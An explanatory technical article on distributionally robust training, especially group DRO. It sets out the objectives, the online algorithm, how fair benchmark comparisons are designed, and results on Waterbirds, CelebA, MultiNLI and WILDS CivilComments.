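# How distributionally robust training performs on the WILDS, subpopulation-shift, tabular and temporal-shift benchmarks

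## What robust objectives minimise and how benchmarks compare them with standard training

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) methods train a model to minimise its worst-case error over a chosen set of data distributions. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training examples. DRO grew out of operations research, and machine-learning researchers adopted it because a model can score well on average and still go wrong consistently for some of its users. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of a speech recogniser with high overall accuracy but systematic errors on minority accents. Such errors barely affect the average when the group is small.

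Group DRO, the best-known robust method in deep learning, needs training examples already sorted into groups and minimises the loss on whichever group the model performs worst on. From 2020 on, several teams compared it and related methods with standard training on public benchmarks, which are collections of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in a known way. Most of the large comparisons date from 2020 to 2023 and used the models of that time. Whether robust training can be expected to help depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Judging whether a measured gain is meaningful also requires knowing how the experimenters tuned each method.

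### Average loss and worst-group loss

A model with parameters θ receives an input x, such as a photograph or a patient record, and predicts a label y. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) gives a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. With n training examples, standard training solves

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

DRO replaces this one average with the largest expected loss over a set U of distributions. If L(θ; Q) is the expected loss of the model under distribution Q, the problem becomes

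min over θ of max over Q in U of L(θ; Q).

The results depend heavily on the choice of U. If U includes every distribution near the training data, it protects against many changes, but the model may use its capacity on distributions that will never occur. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2020) uses prior knowledge to keep U small. It treats the training data as a mixture of m known groups and defines U as every possible mixture of those groups. The method needs group labels only during training.

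Let Lₖ(θ) be the expected loss on group k, and let q₁, …, qₘ be non-negative weights that sum to 1. Group DRO solves

min over θ of max over q of Σₖ qₖ Lₖ(θ) = min over θ of maxₖ Lₖ(θ).

The maximum loss over the infinitely many mixtures equals the maximum over the m groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the worst group's loss, and it equals that loss when all the weight is on the worst group. Equivalently, the objective is linear in the weights q, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible weights. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) and *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) both still start from this formulation.

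Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and another 5%. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 1.0 on the small one. Model B has losses of 0.25 and 0.4. The average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.145 for A and 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2575 for B, so standard training favours A. The worst-group loss is 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so group DRO favours B, even though B's loss on the large group is two and a half times A's.

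A simpler remedy is to fix the group weights in advance, usually at equal shares, and otherwise train as normal. Researchers call this reweighting, or resampling when they change how often each group appears instead of how much it counts. Equal weights also favour B over A, but the two methods favour different models when a third model, C, is included.

| Model | Loss on the 95% group | Loss on the 5% group | Average loss | Loss with equal group weights | Worst-group loss |
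|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.145 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.2575 | 0.325 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Standard training picks A, equal weighting picks C and group DRO picks B. Any fixed weight between about 0.20 and 0.46 on the small group would also have picked B, but nobody knows that range before seeing the losses. Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the group DRO solution also minimises the loss under some fixed weighting. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they built a counterexample with two data points in which the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

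### How the online algorithm works

Neural networks train in small steps, each computed from a few examples, so group DRO needs a version that never has to compute every group's full loss. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it picks a group uniformly at random and draws an example from it. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight.

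Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, present the weight update for all groups at once, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow:

new qₖ = qₖ exp(η Lₖ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(η Lⱼ).

With starting weights of (0.5, 0.5), a step size of 1 and model A's losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the multipliers are exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 and exp(1.0) ≈ 2.718. Multiplying the weights by these gives 0.553 and 1.359, and dividing by their sum, 1.912, gives new weights of about (0.29, 0.71). If the model did not change, a second update would give (0.14, 0.86) and a third (0.06, 0.94), approaching (0, 1), where the worst group has all the weight. In practice the model changes too. The small group now has a weight of 0.71, compared with 0.05 in standard training, so its loss falls, and its weight grows more slowly as the two losses get closer.

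An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at every iteration. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, so they adjusted the group weights gradually instead. They proved that for convex losses, the gap between the worst-group loss and its best achievable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof does not apply to neural networks. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the running time.

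If the step size were zero, the group weights would stay equal and the procedure would be ordinary group-balanced training. Group DRO can therefore outperform standard training through balancing alone, so measuring how much the adaptive weights add requires a comparison with reweighting or resampling. The choice of objective makes no difference when a network is large enough to fit every training example perfectly, because zero loss in every group minimises both the average and the maximum loss. This is why group DRO turned out to need strong regularisation, meaning constraints that stop the network from fitting the training data completely.

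### Robust training without group labels

Training data often lacks group labels. Two other forms of DRO don't need them because they use the losses of individual examples. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) write both as a reweighting of the n training examples, where example i has loss ℓᵢ and a non-negative weight qᵢ, and the weights sum to 1.

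CVaR-DRO takes its name from conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. For a chosen fraction α it minimises

max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ, with every qᵢ at most 1/(αn).

The cap forces the weight to spread over at least αn examples, so the worst case spreads it evenly over the αn examples with the highest losses. The objective is the mean loss of the worst fraction α. Setting α = 1 gives back standard training. An equivalent form is

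min over t of t + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0),

where t settles at the threshold that separates the worst fraction from the rest. Examples below the threshold have no influence on the model.

Chi-squared DRO limits the total departure from equal weights instead of capping each one:

max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ ℓᵢ, with (1/(2n)) Σᵢ (nqᵢ − 1)² at most ρ.

Its equivalent form, which Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive for a wider family of divergences, is

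min over t of t + √(1 + 2ρ) × √((1/n) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − t, 0)²).

As in CVaR-DRO, examples with losses below t don't contribute to the objective. For the rest, the excess over t is squared, so examples with higher losses get more weight, whereas CVaR-DRO weights all examples above t equally.

Both objectives can protect a group that nobody has named. If every member of a group in the worked example has the same loss, CVaR-DRO with α = 0.05 sees a worst-case loss of 1.0 for model A and 0.4 for model B and picks B, as group DRO does. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, pursue the same aim with a procedure that controls the worst case over all subpopulations of a given size. For chi-squared DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that a radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough to bound the loss of any group that makes up at least a share α of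 the data. (They define the divergence without the factor ½, so their radius corresponds to 2ρ above.)

This protection requires a much larger set of distributions. For a group of 5%, the radius in that theorem is 19² = 361, although a group of that size with no overlap with the rest lies at a distance of only 19. A radius of 361 is wide enough to put all the weight on the worst 0.3% of the examples, which may be mislabelled or impossible to predict and need not belong to any group that matters. Hashimoto and colleagues say that their bound is tight when everyone in a group suffers the same loss, and loose when a group that does well on average contains a few very high losses. In the loose case, the method works to improve a group that was already well served. Duchi and Namkoong say that if the actual shift is not the worst case, the robust objective is not guaranteed to beat standard training.

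### Three kinds of shift

Under group DRO's guarantee, a model with a worst-group loss of 0.4 has an expected loss of at most 0.4 on any mixture of the groups. This guarantee is useful on a benchmark only if the test distribution is such a mixture.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, describes the data as a mixture of domains, which are sources of examples such as hospitals, cameras or regions. In subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in the training data, but in different proportions. The test distribution then lies inside the set of distributions that group DRO covers, provided that the groups match the domains and each group has the same distribution in training and testing. Spurious correlations can be described in the same way. In one dataset of sentence pairs, words such as "never" and "nobody" appear mostly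 in pairs whose sentences contradict each other, and a model can learn to predict contradiction from the word alone. If the groups are defined by the label and whether a negation word is present, a test set without that link is another mixture of the same groups.

The assumption that groups stay the same between training and testing can fail. *WILDS* and its successors fix the group definitions in advance, but a group such as "waterbirds photographed on land" may contain different species in training and testing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) allows for changes within groups as well as changes in their proportions.

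Domain generalisation means testing on domains that are absent from training, such as when a model trained on slides from some hospitals is tested on slides from another. The new hospital may have its own scanners and stains, and in general no mixture of the training hospitals' data reproduces its distribution. That distribution therefore lies outside the set group DRO optimises over, so a low worst-hospital loss in training does not bound the loss at the new hospital. Group DRO may still help if a model that performs evenly across the training hospitals relies less on the peculiarities of any one of them, but the objective does not guarantee this. CVaR-DRO and chi-squared DRO, which do not use group labels, have the same limitation because they can only reweight examples already in the training set.

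Temporal shift means training on earlier data and testing on later data. If time changes only how common each group is, the later data stay inside the uncertainty set. Usually, though, new products, slang or treatments also bring inputs that the training years did not contain, and the correct label for an old input may change. Treating each training year as a group does not put the next year in the set. Some datasets combine several kinds of shift. In one *WILDS* dataset of satellite images, the test data come from later years than the training data, and models must also perform well in every world region, all of which appear in training.

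Not all benchmarks separate subpopulation shift from domain generalisation in the same way. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts attribute values with no training examples as subpopulation shift. Under the definitions used here, that case is closer to domain generalisation, and group DRO has no guarantee for it.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison first requires equal tuning, because a robust method usually has more settings to tune. Group DRO adds at least the step size for the group weights. If each method gets a full grid search over its own settings, the one with more settings gets more attempts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced the DomainBed test suite, gave every algorithm the same 20 random draws of hyperparameters for each test domain; Yang and colleagues used 16 for each dataset. Tuning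 can also favour standard training. Pfohl and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate for standard training and reused them for DRO, tuning only the settings particular to the robust methods. This saves computation, but another learning rate might have suited DRO better.

Experimenters must also say how they chose the final model. This choice includes the hyperparameters and when to stop training, and it can cancel the objective's effect. Someone who trains with group DRO but keeps the version with the best average validation accuracy may end up with something like model A. The choice is harder for tests on new domains, because no validation data exactly resemble the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard an algorithm without a selection rule as incomplete. They describe three kinds of rule, which use held-out data from the training domains, each training domain held out in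 turn, or data from the test domain. They call the last kind an oracle, accept it only when researchers declare it and limit its use, and warn against comparing its results with baselines tuned without it. Koh and colleagues instead set aside validation domains distinct from both the training and test domains.

If a comparison gives group labels to only one method, it measures the benefit of the labels together with the benefit of the objective. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that group labels matter most for model selection and much less during training. So standard training should be allowed to select its model by worst-group validation accuracy whenever group DRO is, and the baselines should include simple balancing with the same labels. Yang and colleagues run every method with group labels in both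 training and validation, in validation only, and in neither. When group labels are unavailable in training, their version of group DRO uses the classes as groups.

Random variation is a larger problem for worst-group results than for averages, since the worst group is often small. If a group has 100 test examples and the true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The lowest of several such estimates also tends to fall below the true minimum. The same noise makes model selection less reliable. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that worst-group validation accuracy becomes an unreliable guide as the number of groups grows, and proposes averaging over the few worst groups instead. Repeating runs with different random seeds helps only with the variation that comes from training. Koh and colleagues ran at least three. Yang and colleagues tuned each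 method once and repeated only the best configuration three times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, including the hyperparameter search, and only this procedure shows whether a method won because its search was lucky.

The metric should match what the method minimises. Group DRO targets the worst group, so worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group, is a more natural test of it than average accuracy on unseen domains, the usual measure in domain generalisation. Even on the worst group, a lower loss does not always mean higher accuracy, and losses are not always comparable across groups. If 2% of patients die in one group and 20% in another, a model that knows only these rates has a cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, of about 0.10 on the first group and 0.50 on the second. Group DRO will shift weight towards the second group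 even if no model could do better there. Pfohl and colleagues found this problem in hospital data and tried two fixes. One subtracts the part of each group's loss that is due to the outcome rate, and the other sets the group weights by how well the model ranks patients within each group.

The shift gap is the difference between a model's performance on held-out data like its training data (in-distribution) and on the shifted test data (out-of-distribution). It can reflect harder test data as well as the damage done by the shift, though it is often read as the damage alone. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat fields, where heads of wheat are harder to pick out in dense crops, whatever region the model was trained on. To separate the two effects, they trained a second model on a mix of both regions where the data allowed it, and tested it on the same shifted data. They also ask developers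 to report in-distribution results alongside out-of-distribution ones, because a method that improves both may have produced a better model without making it less sensitive to the shift.

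## Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, where group DRO first beat standard training

Group DRO owes its reputation to three datasets, Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In each, an attribute that should be irrelevant predicts the correct label for most training examples and the wrong one for a small remainder. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds and adapted the other two from existing collections. With group DRO, they raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points over a tuned standard model, but only after they stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. In later experiments, most of that gain came from the last layer of the network. One team also found that a better-tuned standard model leaves much less room for improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA.

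### Three datasets, each with a rare group

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | male or female | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word or none | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word |

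Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, each type is split evenly between water and land, because otherwise the rare combinations would have too few images to measure performance on them. The even split also makes it easier to choose hyperparameters. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set in practice would probably be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning noisier.

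CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, but only 2% of the men, so a network can get most hair colours right by recognising gender. In MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs mentioned earlier, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. Because of how crowd workers produced the data, 76% of the training pairs with "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. The official test set is accessible only through online leaderboards, which do not give accuracy by group, so Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the public data into new training, validation and test sets.

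### Results under ordinary and strong regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues started from ResNet-50, an image network already trained on ImageNet photos, for the two image tasks and from the language model BERT for MultiNLI. They tuned the learning rate for standard training and reused it for group DRO, then varied how closely the networks could fit the training data.

They first trained with ordinary settings until the networks got nearly every training example right, which took up to 300 passes through the data (epochs). In a second set of runs, they discouraged large weights by strengthening the L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. In a third set, they stopped training early, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT. Finally, they combined the strong penalty with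 a group adjustment, which changes the objective so that small groups count for more.

| Setting | Dataset | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, standard | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
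| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| Strong L2 penalty and group adjustment | Waterbirds | – | 93.7 | – | 90.5 |
| Strong L2 penalty and group adjustment | CelebA | – | 93.4 | – | 87.8 |

All figures are test accuracies in per cent. There is no MultiNLI row for the strong penalty because every value Sagawa and colleagues tried left BERT's worst-group accuracy about the same or lower.

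Under ordinary settings, group DRO gained nothing over standard training on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly under these settings, but group DRO was 17 points ahead on Waterbirds. Two networks can both fit every training example and still differ on new ones, so the path each method took during training may explain the lead.

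The leads in the regularised rows are misleadingly large. Early stopping puts group DRO 79 points ahead on Waterbirds, mainly because standard training's worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 6.7%. Anyone selecting for worst-group accuracy would reject that standard model, so a fairer test compares each method at its best. Sagawa and colleagues did this by searching over penalty strengths and stopping times for every method and keeping the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They searched over group adjustments at only one penalty strength, so that group DRO would not get many more attempts than the other methods. They also included a baseline that samples equally often from each group.

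| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, group DRO | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 | 94.9 | 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

Compared with standard training, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MultiNLI, and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The standard errors on the worst-group figures range from 1.1 to 3.7 points and account for the limited number of test examples but not for variation between training runs.

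Group DRO also beat standard training when the groups were only approximately right. In a further CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for standard training.

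### Why regularisation restores the gain

Once every training loss is zero, both objectives are met and the adaptive group weights stop changing, because each group's multiplier becomes exp(0) = 1. Any remaining weakness comes from the gap between training and test accuracy, which varies widely between groups. On CelebA under ordinary settings, the standard network's accuracy on its worst group, which is rare in the training data, fell from 99.9% in training to 41.1% in testing, while its average accuracy fell only from 100% to 94.8%.

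A strong penalty keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so it must misclassify some examples, and the objective determines which ones. With the penalty on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.4% in training and 37.8% in testing under standard training, compared with 93.4% and 86.7% under group DRO. Both gaps between training and test accuracy are far smaller than the 59 points under ordinary settings, so high worst-group accuracy in training now meant high accuracy in testing too. Under standard training, the penalty alone lowered worst-group accuracy.

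Even then, the gap was uneven. In the penalised Waterbirds model, the smallest group lost 15.4 points between training and testing and the largest lost 1.0. The group adjustment compensates for this by minimising

maxₖ [Lₖ(θ) + C/√nₖ],

where nₖ is the number of training examples in group k and C is a constant to be tuned. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land count as if their loss were 0.27 higher, and the 3,498 landbirds on land as if theirs were 0.03 higher. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. At C = 4 the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. The adjustment cannot help standard training, because there it only adds a constant to the average loss.

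Idrissi and colleagues confirmed that group DRO depends heavily on regularisation. Across these three datasets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments, its worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.3 points without early stopping and strong penalties. Subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest, lost only 1.5 points. Theory for linear models suggests why. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, unregularised logistic regression ends up at the boundary with the widest margin, whatever positive weights the examples carry, so reweighting examples cannot move the boundary, although removing them can.

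### Balanced data and a stronger baseline

Simple balancing could explain much of the gain. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 hyperparameter settings per method, with five runs of each. Subsampling scored 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, while group DRO scored 87.1% and 86.9%. Group DRO clearly won only on MultiNLI, with 78.0% against 69.6% for the best balancing method. Only 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation, because equal groups would leave about 9,000 of the 206,175 pairs.

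Idrissi and colleagues' standard models also did far better than earlier ones, reaching worst-group accuracies of 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA. Group DRO's advantage over these models shrinks to 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA, but remains 10.4 points on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues searched over batch sizes from 2 to 128, whereas Sagawa and colleagues kept 128 for the image networks, and the best standard run on Waterbirds used a batch of 4. Neither team isolated the cause of the improvement. The high baseline depends on group labels in the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for standard training and 14.9 for group DRO, averaged over the four datasets. Most other teams report results for standard models that are closer to the original ones, and group DRO also led on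 all three datasets in the twelve-dataset suite of Yang and colleagues.

### Similar features, different last layers

In a classifier such as ResNet-50, all the layers but the last turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land may have failed to learn features of the bird, or it may have learned them but given the background too much weight in the last layer.

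Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues separated these possibilities in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), using a method from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained networks with each objective, froze everything except the last layer, and fitted a new last layer on validation data with equal numbers of examples from every group. If group DRO had learned better features, it should have kept its lead with the new last layer. The tuning favoured group DRO, because they chose its learning rate, weight decay and group adjustment to maximise worst-group validation accuracy but did not tune standard training for the worst group.

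| Dataset | Standard | Standard, new last layer | Group DRO, early stopping | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |

Before the last-layer replacement, group DRO led standard training by 21.8 points on Waterbirds, 46.6 on CelebA and 6.0 on MultiNLI. Afterwards, it trailed by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and led by 1.7 on CelebA and 0.7 on MultiNLI. A new last layer also did not improve the best group DRO models, which suggests that they already weighted their features almost as well as possible. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO improves on standard training mainly by making better use of features that standard training also learns.

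This finding also changes the explanation of why regularisation matters. When Izmailov and colleagues trained group DRO without early stopping, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 66.3%, but retraining the last layer raised it to 90.4%. Long training had harmed the last layer's weighting of the features but left the useful features intact. Similarly, standard CelebA models trained without an L2 penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below models with the best penalty strength, but the highest once their last layers were retrained. Strong regularisation seems to help mostly by keeping the last layer from relying on the spurious attribute.

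The comparison helps diagnose the features, but it isn't an even contest between training methods, because the new last layer learns from validation examples with group labels, whereas group DRO uses them only to choose a model. On Waterbirds, the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such fresh examples. They kept their model's features fixed and fitted the last layer on balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 examples, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

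Wang and colleagues also found that replacing the last layer narrows the differences between training methods. Four versions of their method scored between 69.0% and 81.2% on Waterbirds before the replacement, and between 90.3% and 91.6% after it. None of the four was group DRO, so the result supports the pattern Izmailov and colleagues described but does not repeat their comparison.

Last-layer retraining seems to help mainly when the data used for refitting are better balanced across groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) examines why the method sometimes helps even when the held-out data are unbalanced. Its measurements did not support the initial hypothesis that fitting the training set makes the features of each class collapse towards a single point, which would not happen on held-out data. Retraining the last layer brought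 no improvement over standard training when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, but a large improvement when the groups were better balanced. Group DRO's adaptive weights and a balanced refit therefore both appear to work by giving rare groups more influence on the last layer.

Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning because pre-trained networks already have most of the features they need. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a last layer on the balanced validation data, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. ConvNext, a larger network pre-trained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird, reached 94% without any training of its features on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Training on the target data mattered more on CelebA, where the best result was 88.3% without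 it and 92.2% with it.

A network can have good worst-group accuracy and still represent the background. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) plots in two dimensions the features that networks learn on Waterbirds. The images cluster mainly by background after standard training and less so after group DRO, though images of the same type of bird still visibly separate by background. Such plots can distort distances, so they are only suggestive. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) concluded from medical data that last-layer retraining can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

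### When the rare group itself changes

In the original experiments, the rare groups in the test set resembled those in the training set. Jo, Kim and Chae made them differ in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. In their version of Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl, such as mallards, while the test images of that group show only seabirds, such as gulls. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set don't wear glasses, while those in the test set do. The label and the attribute still define the same groups, but the smallest group contains different kinds of images in training and test.

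| Dataset | Group DRO, original data | Group DRO, changed rare group | Hierarchical method, original data | Hierarchical method, changed rare group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

On CelebA, group DRO lost almost 30 points when tested on blond men with glasses. No blond man in the training data wore glasses, so this test falls outside group DRO's guarantee, which covers only new mixtures of the training groups. Part of the loss may come from the photographs being harder to classify. Jo and colleagues can't rule this out because they did not report a model trained on blond men with glasses and tested on the same images.

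On Waterbirds, group DRO seemed to improve when the test became harder. Jo and colleagues attribute this to label errors in the original dataset, where three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original split, so the change of species lowered its score by 2.4 points. The label errors had lowered its score on the standard benchmark by 3.5 points, which is more than many of the differences between competing methods. Hill and colleagues mention the same problem but follow the usual practice of keeping the uncorrected labels, so their results are comparable with older ones.

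The hierarchical method of Jo and colleagues adds a second worst case inside each group. At each step it moves an example's features by up to ε/√nₖ in the direction that raises the loss, so examples from small groups can move further. It then updates the group weights and the network as group DRO does. The method recovered 12 of the 30 points lost on CelebA. Three other methods that use group labels also did poorly on the changed data, with worst-group accuracies between 50.3% and 60.6%.

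Jo and colleagues did not test standard training on the changed datasets, where it might have lost as much as group DRO did. Their results show that 89.3% on CelebA overstates how well group DRO can perform when a rare group changes, but not whether its lead over standard training shrinks.

Extreme scarcity of minority-group examples also limits group DRO. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* also reports tests on images of digits whose colour predicts the label. As the strength of the correlation rose from 80% to 95%, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell only from 73.1% to 70.7%, but at 99% it dropped to 38.7%. At 99%, standard training reached 8.5% and resampling reached 45.4% (with a standard deviation of 10 points). Group DRO still far outperformed standard training, but it had lost its small lead over resampling.

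### Old baselines in new papers

Recent papers add less new evidence on the original comparison than their tables suggest, because some of their figures come from earlier work. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues listed group DRO at 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, the same figures that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020. They state that they took their baselines from published results obtained under different protocols. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives 90.6% and 89.3%, which match the figures of Jo and colleagues, including the error margins, and so probably come from the same runs. Group DRO's apparent gain also depends on the baseline for standard training, which Wang and colleagues list at 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA, well below the 85.5% and 79.7% that Idrissi and colleagues obtained.

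Their own method scored 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA without group labels for the training examples, although it used labelled validation data to fit the last layer. Both scores are slightly above the published group DRO figures, so matching the high scores of 2020 no longer requires group labels throughout the training set.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) contains new runs on Waterbirds and CelebA. It compares standard training with several robust methods, including a version of group DRO that refits only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84% for standard training, while the robust methods averaged between 63% and 95%. The main analysis leaves out 33 of the 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy was too low, which may overstate the performance of the methods that failed most often. All methods used the same features,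 so the differences between them must come from how each one fits the last layer, where Izmailov and colleagues had found most of group DRO's gain.

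## CivilComments, the WILDS dataset where group DRO helped

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset, and a method that handles an artificial shift may fail on a natural one. In 2020 and 2021, Koh and colleagues built WILDS from ten datasets whose shifts arise in real use. The test data come, for example, from new wildlife cameras, a new hospital, later satellite images or unfamiliar code repositories. The researchers kept only datasets on which the shift substantially lowered a standard model's performance. They fixed the data splits, a default model and a metric for each dataset, and they host a public leaderboard. Five of the ten datasets test on domains absent from training, and four combine new domains with a subpopulation shift. CivilComments is the only one with just a subpopulation shift, and the only one on which group DRO beat standard training.

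Its gain on the worst group was 14 percentage points. Standard training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments gained 13.

### Sixteen overlapping groups of comments

CivilComments contains 448,000 comments on online articles, and the task is to decide whether each one is toxic. At least ten crowd workers rated each comment, and the majority vote became its label. Crowd workers also marked which of eight identities a comment mentions: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black or White. Comments that mention some of these identities are toxic more often than other comments, so a model may learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and flag a harmless question such as "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?"

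Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole articles to the training (269,038 comments), validation (45,180) or test set (133,782). They score a model by its lowest accuracy across sixteen groups, which are the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. If the groups were not split by label, a model could reach equal accuracy for two identities by wrongly flagging comments about one and missing toxic comments about the other. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities, and comments that mention none belong to no group.

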